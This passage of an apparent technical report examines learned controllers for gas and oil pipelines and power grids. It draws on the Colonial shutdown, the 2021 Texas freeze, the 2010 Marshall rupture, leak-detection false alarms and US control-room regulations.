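The connection was known before 2021. In February 2011, an Arctic front had shut down both generators and gas facilities in the southwest. FERC describes the 2021 freeze as the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger the American grid. Its announcement, *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*, calls for stronger rules on preparing for cold and on coordination.

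### The two failures on Perrow's chart

The Colonial shutdown moves the pipeline to the right on Perrow's chart, toward the complex side, without making it more tightly coupled. The pipeline is mostly linear in normal operation, but the attack exposed a dependence between office computers and pumps, and the company took days to find out how far the trouble had spread. The fuel supply remained loosely coupled because of the storage tanks. During that week, the pipeline therefore belonged in the lower right of the chart with universities and research firms. Giving ordinary employees authority suits systems in that quadrant, and Colonial's rule on stopping work gave them that authority.

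The Colonial shutdown began with a deliberate criminal attack, so it fits Perrow's theory of accidents only loosely. However, the attackers may not have intended to stop the fuel, since Blount said that DarkSide does not typically attack control systems. If so, the disruption came from an interaction between the attack, the company's caution and its dependence on business software, which is close to the kind of accident Perrow described.

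In Texas, the gas and electricity systems together belong near the top of the chart, because power stations had almost no stored fuel and ERCOT at one point had only minutes to act. They also belong further right than the electric grid alone, because each industry affected the other through equipment that its own operators couldn't see. But the failure was mostly a component failure accident. The cold disabled wells and generators in ways that engineers understood, and the 2011 freeze had been a warning about the rest. The failure also doesn't meet Perrow's stricter test, because an industry trying very hard to be safe would have acted on that warning.

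For the seven questions, the central equipment at Colonial is the business software the pipeline relied on, and the baseline is a pipeline that can run without it. In Texas, the central equipment is the gas equipment that needed grid power, and the baseline is gas equipment with its own power supply.

| Question | Colonial's business programs | Texas gas equipment on grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Yes: an attack on one network affected every line | Yes: a power cut could stop wells, processing plants and compressors together |
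| New feedback loop? | No | Yes: less power meant less gas, which meant less power |
| Interacting controls? | Little | Yes: cuts that protected the frequency also reduced the fuel supply |
| Indirect information? | Yes: staff had to infer whether the control network was clean | Partly: dispatchers saw output fall but not the gas shortage behind it |
| Behaviour nobody understands? | Partly: nobody knew for days how far the attack had reached | Little: the 2011 freeze had shown the danger |
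| Less time to intervene? | Little: customers had fuel in tanks | Yes: power stations had almost no gas in store |
| Lost fallback? | Yes: few staff could still run the pipeline by hand | Yes: equipment without its own generator stopped when the power did |

### Controllers that depend on data links

A learned controller on a pipeline like Colonial's would probably take some data from the business network, such as delivery schedules, demand forecasts and electricity prices for the pumps. If the company disconnected that network, the controller would lose these inputs and have to stop or continue with old values that might look normal.

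Retraining also makes a controller depend on data transfers. The Jiangsu voltage agent retrained twice a week, so measurements had to leave the control system and new versions of the agent had to enter it. On a pipeline, an intruder could use either transfer to get in. Engineers can install a one-way hardware link that lets data out and nothing in. Staff would then have to check each new version and carry it into the control network by hand, and would probably retrain the controller less often.

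Both dependences affect whether the supervisor stops the pipeline. Every extra connection raises p, the chance that an attack has reached the controls, so the supervisor has reason to stop more often. If the staff can no longer run the line without the controller, each stop also lasts longer and C rises. The controller could therefore make a shutdown more likely and more expensive, even if its decisions were always good.

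After an attack, staff would also have to decide whether to trust the controller. They could compare its neural network with an offline copy, number by number, in a few seconds, as easily as they could check a list of pump settings. This would show whether someone had altered the controller since its last approved version, but not whether someone had tampered with the training data months earlier.

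A utility or pipeline company can test for these problems before it relies on a controller by disconnecting the business network on a quiet day and checking whether the controller still works and whether the staff can manage without it. Colonial had practised its response to cyberattacks in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined event. Staff can learn whom to call this way, but they can't discover that the pumps depend on a program they have overlooked.

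### Controllers that see one network

No controller could have avoided the power cuts in Texas, because almost half of the generation was offline. A good one might have helped operators choose which circuits to cut and how to rotate the outages. But a controller trained only on the electric grid would treat a gas compressor station like any other customer and could cut its power.

A load-shedding agent might even disconnect the compressors before other loads. HADREC's agents, for example, lose reward for low voltage as well as for the load they cut. Large motors draw a lot of reactive power when the voltage is low, so disconnecting one can help the voltage more than disconnecting the same amount of heating. An agent that had learned this would make the right choice for the next ten seconds, but the lost gas would have no effect in its simulator.

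Adding the gas network to the simulator would not be enough, because the harm comes hours after the decision that causes it. Reinforcement learning discounts a reward k steps ahead to γᵏ of its value. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a loss of generation ten hours later is 120 steps away and counts for about 30 per cent of its value. If the agent decides every second, a loss only one hour later is 3,600 steps away and counts for practically nothing. Developers would have to set γ much closer to 1 or penalize the agent immediately for every gas facility it disconnects.

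It is simpler to have a conventional program block any command to disconnect a listed gas facility, because the agent then doesn't have to understand why the facility matters. But this rule protects only the facilities on the list, and in 2021 the lists were incomplete because many gas companies had not registered their equipment. A developer could not have made up for this with better training, since the missing information was in another industry's records.

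## Learned control of pipelines

A pipeline company usually has good records of its pumps and valves, but a learned controller would have to infer what the oil or gas is doing from the same scattered readings that operators use. When a pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, the operators misinterpreted such readings for 17 hours and twice pumped more oil into the broken pipe. Software meant to run pipelines or detect leaks should be able to interpret the readings better than they did.

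### What operators decide

On an oil line, an operator decides which pumps to run, in what order to start them, what pressure each station should hold and which valves to open. The operator also decides whether to stop the line because of a strange reading. The compressors on a gas line allow further choices. *Gas network value chain optimization considering compressor capacity constraints* describes compressors that work in series or in parallel, stations that let gas bypass them, and lines that can reverse their flow.

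An oil line is most tightly coupled when its flow changes. If a valve suddenly slows the oil, then

pressure rise = density × wave speed × change in velocity.

Stopping oil that flows at 1 metre per second, with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic metre, in a pipe where pressure waves travel at 1,000 metres per second, raises the pressure by 850 × 1,000 × 1 = 850,000 pascals, or 8.5 bar. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the highest pressure at Marshall just before the rupture at about 33.5 bar. A surge of 8.5 bar would have increased that by about a quarter.

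The surge reaches its full size only if the flow stops before the wave travels to the far end of the pipe and back. On a 50-kilometre section the round trip takes 100 seconds, so operators close valves slowly and stop pumps in sequence. A program that makes one decision a minute could not correct a mistake in time, because the wave covers 60 kilometres between decisions. Local relays and relief valves have to protect the pipe instead. A simulator with one-minute steps would also leave most surges out of an agent's training.

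Gas at 60 bar has a density of about 50 kilograms per cubic metre, and its pressure waves travel at about 400 metres per second, so the same change in velocity raises the pressure by only 0.2 bar. Gas usually flows several times faster than oil, but surges are still less of a concern on a gas line than a shortage that develops over several hours.

### Compressor control

Many compressors burn part of the gas they move, so companies want to run them as little as possible while keeping customers' pressure high enough. *Optimal compression in natural gas networks* (Misra, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reported that many pipelines relied on operators' intuition and experience to do this. In tests on models of real pipelines, the paper's optimisation method, which involves no learning, consistently did better than imitations of existing practice. A learned controller could therefore do better than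 an experienced operator and still be no better than ordinary optimisation software.

One recent method uses learning for only a small part of the problem. In *Optimal Control of Dynamic Gas Networks Using Gaussian Processes with Chance-Constraint Reformulation* (2026), a physics-based program minimises the total power of three compressors on a simulated network. Gas enters at about 34 bar, and pressures have to stay between 30 and 60 bar. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions, replaces the direct check on the lower limit. The usual form of such a constraint is

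predicted pressure − z × uncertainty ≥ 30 bar,

where z sets the accepted risk. With z = 1.64, the risk is about 5 per cent if the errors follow a normal distribution. If the uncertainty is 0.5 bar, the program has to aim for at least 30.8 bar.

The researchers also tried removing the equations for the pressure drop along each pipe, because the model had learned from solutions that already included them. This caused at most two more violations of the minimum pressure at each tolerance they tested. They kept the equations in later tests because these require little computation.

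Reinforcement learning often handles limits through penalties instead. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) gives a clear example from a factory's compressed-air system. The agent's reward is

−(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty).

The pressure penalty is a constant times the fraction by which the pressure exceeds a reference value. An agent trained this way will exceed the reference whenever the savings outweigh the penalty. The formula does not penalize low pressure. A gas pipeline would need such a penalty, or a fixed minimum pressure, because low pressure can cut off customers.

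Guo (2026) applies reinforcement learning to emergencies on gas networks and reports 13.2 per cent lower energy use and an average response time of 0.96 seconds. In the "level 6" emergency tests, the "safety retention rate" was 91.7 per cent. If this is the share of cases in which the network stayed within its safety limits, the network left them in about one case in twelve, which would be too often for a controller without an independent check. The speed is also less useful than it seems, because linepack usually gives gas operators much longer than a second to respond.

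Running a pipeline at lower pressure to save energy can shorten that time. A line 100 kilometres long and 0.9 metres in internal diameter has a volume of about 64,000 cubic metres, so each bar of pressure stores roughly that much gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. Suppose customers take 100,000 cubic metres an hour more than suppliers put in. If the average pressure starts 10 bar above the lowest usable level, the line can cover the shortfall for 6.4 hours. If a controller has saved fuel by running 5 bar lower, the line can cover it for only 3.2 hours. A program that minimises compressor power may run the line without this extra gas unless engineers require a minimum linepack.

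Another agent advises dispatchers on which stations' settings to change after a fault. A Chinese study of this method, *基于历史经验与深度强化学习的天然气管网故障处置调控站场优选方法*, uses 1,847 records of faults on a real gas network from 2020 to 2024. The agent chose exactly the same stations as the experts in 82.3 per cent of the test cases. But training rewards it for matching the experts' plans, not for improving on them, so if the experts consistently misread some kind of fault, the agent will learn to do the same.

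### Leak detection and false alarms

The basic test for a leak is to compare what enters a pipe with what leaves it:

missing volume = inflow − outflow − increase in the volume stored.

The volume stored in a pipeline is difficult to calculate because it changes with pressure. Conventional leak-detection programs calculate it with a hydraulic model. A learned detector can instead classify patterns of readings after training on examples of leaks. Another type, the autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and raises an alarm when it reconstructs new readings poorly.

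Examples of leaks are scarce. *Information-Driven Rule Reduction in Belief Rule Bases for Complex System Modeling* uses leak data from a British pipeline more than 100 kilometres long. The 2,008 samples, taken every ten seconds, cover less than six hours. A model could fit these data very well and still perform poorly on a large rupture during a shutdown.

Autoencoders can learn from normal operation, but a detector that applies a fixed threshold to their reconstruction error can miss part of a leak. *Research on a Novel Unsupervised-Learning-Based Pipeline Leak Detection Method* explains that the error rises sharply when a leak begins and may then fall as the leak continues, because the model learns to reconstruct the leak as well.

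False alarms are a problem for older methods too. A 2019 review, *Recent Advances in Pipeline Monitoring and Oil Leakage Detection Technologies*, lists high false-alarm rates for several techniques, including the dynamic models that many oil pipelines use. More sensitive settings tend to find more leaks but also give more false alarms, as they did for every method in *Detectability of controlled leaks in an Andean water transmission main*, a field test on a water main. The same paper cites studies in which learning from many labelled events reduced false alarms.

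*Constant false alarm rate detection of pipeline leakage based on acoustic sensors* (An, Huang and Li, 2023) describes a detector that uses no machine learning and instead adjusts its alarm threshold to keep the false-alarm rate steady. In simulated leaks on a real pipeline, the detector was right 84.6 per cent of the time for 5-millimetre holes and 98 per cent for 10-millimetre holes.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose it makes one decision a minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions. It will then give about 53 false alarms a year. If the line leaks once in ten years and the detector always catches the leak, only about one alarm in 530 is real. Operators who have investigated hundreds of false alarms will expect the next alarm to be false too.

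### Software sold as autonomous

Some companies already sell software that automates pipeline operations. Valve World's *CruxOCM announces expanded implementation* reports that a single start-up or shutdown can take hundreds or thousands of manual commands. In an announcement about its work for the American company Phillips 66, the Canadian supplier CruxOCM claims that its pipeBOT software can reduce that number by as much as 85 per cent.

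Most of pipeBOT appears to be engineered rules. World Pipelines' *CruxOCM executes proof of concept with Cenit* covers a trial with a Colombian pipeline company and describes the automatic execution of control-room procedures, which engineers can write down step by step. Remote Rocketship's job-board page *Remote Jobs at CruxOCM* describes CruxOCM's products as combining machine learning with traditional process control. This is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the learned part chooses commands or only supplies forecasts.

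World Pipelines reports the supplier's claims that pipeBOT reaches target flow rates faster and reduces the fatigue that repeated pressure changes cause in the pipe. Nobody appears to have published an independent test. Carefully timed commands could produce both benefits without any learning. A faster start also changes the oil's velocity sooner, so engineers would have to check whether it causes surges.

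Pipeline companies' announcements provide little evidence that learned software was controlling pumps or compressors in 2025 and 2026. *Natural gas pipeline operator drives major emissions reductions with AI-powered compression optimization*, an undated page by the software supplier AVEVA, describes one possible example. It credits AVEVA's software with 180 improvements at TC Energy, which has more than 1,000 compressors in North America, and with avoiding 54,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases. But the phrase "actionable optimization opportunities" suggests that staff decided which improvements to adopt.

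The saving is also small for a network of that size. The compressors total 11.3 million horsepower, or 8.4 gigawatts. If they ran at a third of that on average and turned a third of their fuel's energy into work, they would emit roughly 15 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The 54,000 tonnes saved would be less than half a per cent of one year's emissions.

### The rupture at Marshall

The pipeline at Marshall, Line 6B, belonged to the Canadian company Enbridge and carried heavy crude oil from Indiana to Ontario. At 5:55 p.m. Eastern time on 25 July 2010, an operator in Edmonton, Alberta, began a planned ten-hour shutdown. As part of it, he raised the pressure held at a valve downstream of Marshall from 3.4 to 13.8 bar. About 45 seconds later the pipe burst. The NTSB attributes the rupture to cracks that had grown in corroded metal, so the pressure change at most triggered the failure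 of an already weakened pipe.

The pump station at Marshall shut down by itself, and low-pressure alarms appeared in Edmonton. Within minutes the leak-detection program gave its most serious alarm. An analyst who interpreted its alarms blamed column separation, a gap that forms in the liquid when low pressure turns some of the oil to vapour. The alarm then cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the staff were reassured that it had cleared.

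Column separation, a gap in the oil, can look like a rupture because in both cases the pressure is low and more oil goes in than comes out. But pumping eventually fills a gap, and the pressure recovers.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The shift lead estimated that about 20 minutes of pumping would close the gap, but the operator pumped for about an hour. Oil was entering at 396,000 gallons (1.5 million litres) an hour, and the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told the terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". After talking with the analyst, an on-call supervisor approved a second start, which lasted half an hour and failed in the same way.

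Nobody in Edmonton asked anyone near Marshall to look for oil until after ten in the morning. A regional manager then thought a search unnecessary, partly because nobody had called to report a leak, and he was willing to allow a third start. Residents had been calling emergency services about a strong smell since the previous evening, but firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none. At 11:17 a gas company employee called Enbridge about oil in a creek, and the staff closed the valves within minutes.

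The pipeline spilled about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres), 81 per cent of it during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. By the time of the NTSB report, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

In Perrow's terms, the rupture was a component failure. An inspection in 2005 had found the defect where the pipe later burst, and Enbridge had not repaired it. The complexity was in the monitoring, as in Ohio in 2003. Enbridge had closed the valves at another pump station, Niles, for an inspection, and during the first restart the leak-detection program was using pressure readings that no longer represented conditions in the line. The shutdown, the closed station and the rupture all affected the same few readings. The coupling was loose, because Enbridge could safely have left the oil in the pipe while somebody drove to Marshall.

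Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff attributed the signs of a rupture in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then required operators to stop a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. At Marshall, the shift lead relied on a draft procedure that allowed more time. The NTSB found that staff had become used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

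### Whether learned software would have corrected the mistake

A classifier trained on Enbridge's own alarm records would probably have reinforced the mistake. Analysts received 1.6 to 4.2 calls per shift about leak alarms in 2010, and one of them estimated that three in five were due to column separation. The records would have contained many alarms with that explanation and very few ruptures. The classifier's output would also have looked like an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same analysts' judgments.

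Better inputs could have led to a different answer. The ground near Marshall is fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely. Staff had blamed it for only three leak alarms on Line 6B since July 2009, none of them near Marshall. Software can combine such evidence with Bayes' rule:

odds of a rupture = earlier odds × (chance of the evidence with a rupture / chance of the evidence with column separation).

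Suppose one leak alarm in 1,000 is caused by a rupture, so the odds of a rupture are 1 to 999 before considering other evidence. Suppose also that an alarm on flat ground is 20 times as likely with a rupture as with column separation, and an hour of pumping without pressure is 50 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,000, making them about even. These invented figures show how evidence can make a rare explanation likely. Much lower odds would still have justified sending someone to look.

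An autoencoder might have detected the rupture when it happened, but operators already had alarms then. By the restart, the line had been at zero pressure for ten hours, which a detector that updates itself could have learned to classify as normal. Any detector would also have had to account for the closed station at Niles, and one trained only on steady operation might have raised so many alarms during a restart that the staff ignored them.

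A learned pump controller could have made things worse. If its reward depended on reaching a target pressure, training would favor responding to low pressure by starting more pumps, as the operators did. On a small leak, it might restore the pressure so well that it hid the main sign of trouble. Operators would then have to notice that the pumps were working harder than usual. The human operator at Marshall at least said "Something about this feels wrong" after the second attempt.

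Ordinary software could have prevented most of the spill by enforcing the ten-minute rule and then blocking any restart until somebody had inspected the line. The two restarts added about 683,000 gallons. Ten minutes of pumping at the highest reported rate would have added only 66,000, making the spill almost three-quarters smaller. Staff would sometimes have found the block a nuisance, since column separation does happen and more pumping cures it. They would need a way to override the block, but overriding it should require evidence from outside the control room.

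Developers can easily test any new leak detector by replaying the recordings of both restarts at Marshall and checking when it gives an alarm, provided that they kept those recordings out of the training data. They should also replay restarts with real column separation, because a detector that gives an alarm at every restart would pass the first test but be useless.

### American control-room rules

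Two federal regulations cover pipeline control rooms in the United States, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids. PHMSA's *Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009) created both. Companies had until August 2011 to write the required procedures, so the deadline had not yet passed when the Marshall spill happened.

The current liquid rule, in eCFR's *Control room management*, requires companies to define what operators may do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It also requires them to:

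- check control-room displays against field equipment when they add or move equipment, or make other changes that affect safety;
- test backup SCADA systems, and a communication plan for running the line by hand, at least once a year;
- identify safety-related points with false or suppressed alarms every month;
- give operators enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep;
- train operators to deal with abnormal conditions that occur together or in sequence.

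Since January 2018, companies have also had to train control-room staff as teams, which the NTSB had recommended after Marshall.

The gas rule has the same purpose but was initially less demanding in some respects. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010) explains that the liquid rule adopted an entire industry standard for SCADA displays, whereas the gas rule adopted only parts of it. Liquid companies also had to verify safety-related alarm settings whenever they calibrated or changed the instruments. *Control Room Management* (2016), a set of slides by the state regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, counts both remote commands and telephone instructions as part of a controller's work.

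In these rules a "controller" is a person. The liquid rule does not mention machine learning, but some of its requirements would limit the risks of learned software. For example, the yearly test of manual operation helps preserve a fallback. PHMSA's case against Colonial concerned preparation for manual operation.

Other requirements fit learned controllers less well. An engineer can check that one pressure gauge matches one number on a screen, but a neural network may combine hundreds of readings. The rule also requires a formal process for physical changes to equipment or configuration, and a company might argue that retraining a network is not such a change. PHMSA already clarifies its rules in documents such as *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), and could use a similar document to explain how companies should test and record a retrained controller.

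### The seven questions for gas and oil lines

The baseline for both columns is an operator with SCADA, local protection and conventional software. In the gas column, the assumed change is a learned controller that sets compressors directly. In the oil column, it is learned pump control and a learned leak detector.

| Question | Gas line | Oil line |
|---|---|---|
| Common-mode link? | Partly: one program sets many stations, but local protection remains | Yes, if pump control and leak detection share readings |
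| New feedback loop? | Little, unless the controller retrains on pressures that it caused | Partly: the controller may pump harder into a leak and then learn from the result |
| Interacting controls? | Partly: each station changes the pressure at the next | Yes: pumps, valves and surge protection affect the same pressure wave |
| Indirect information? | Partly: a predicted margin may replace a calculated pressure | Yes: a leak score adds another inference to indirect readings |
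| Behaviour nobody understands? | Little for a learned limit inside an optimiser, more for a reinforcement-learning agent | Yes during restarts and ruptures, which are rare in training data |
| Less time to intervene? | Yes, if it saves fuel by reducing linepack | Partly: surges were already too fast for people, but faster starts leave less time to recognise a leak |
| Lost fallback? | Partly: less stored gas, and operators with less practice | Partly: operators lose practice at starting and stopping the line by hand |

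On a gas line, the most serious of these effects come from saving energy, and a conventional optimiser could cause them too. A fixed minimum for linepack would prevent much of the problem but reduce the energy savings, so developers should report those savings with the minimum in place.

An oil line needs more separation between its programs. The leak detector should have some readings of its own, and the pump controller should not be able to cancel the detector's alarms. A company could also let the detector stop the pumps but never start them. If every alarm stopped the line, the detector with 53 false alarms a year would stop it about once a week. The company could avoid most of these stops by stopping the line only when a large volume stays missing for several minutes, as it did during both restarts at Marshall.
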